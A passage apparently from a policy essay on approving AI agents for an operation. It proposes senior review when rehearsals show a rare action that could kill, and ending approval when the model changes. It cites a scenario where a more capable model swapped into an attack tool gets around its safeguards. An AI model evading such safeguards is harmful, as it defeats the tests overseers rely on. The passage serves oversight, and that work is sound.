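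The memorandum sets two thresholds for death or serious injury. Officials lack the power to approve an operation that is "likely" to cause either, but a company must report a reasonable belief that an approved operation "may" do so. This gap matters for agents because their worst actions tend to be rare. An approval file could close it by requiring a more senior official to decide whenever a rehearsal produces an action that could have killed someone, even if this happens only once in 600 runs.

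Approval should end when the model changes, even if the new model is better. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds good safeguards into an attack tool, and a user or provider who then swaps in a more capable model that can get around them. The rest of the tool is unchanged, but the old tests no longer show how it will behave. If that happened the night before the tanker operation, the staff could rehearse again and miss 02:00, use a reviewed script if they had prepared one, or ask the commander to accept the new model untested. If the commander accepted it, the staff should record that in the file as a new decision with no test runs to support it.
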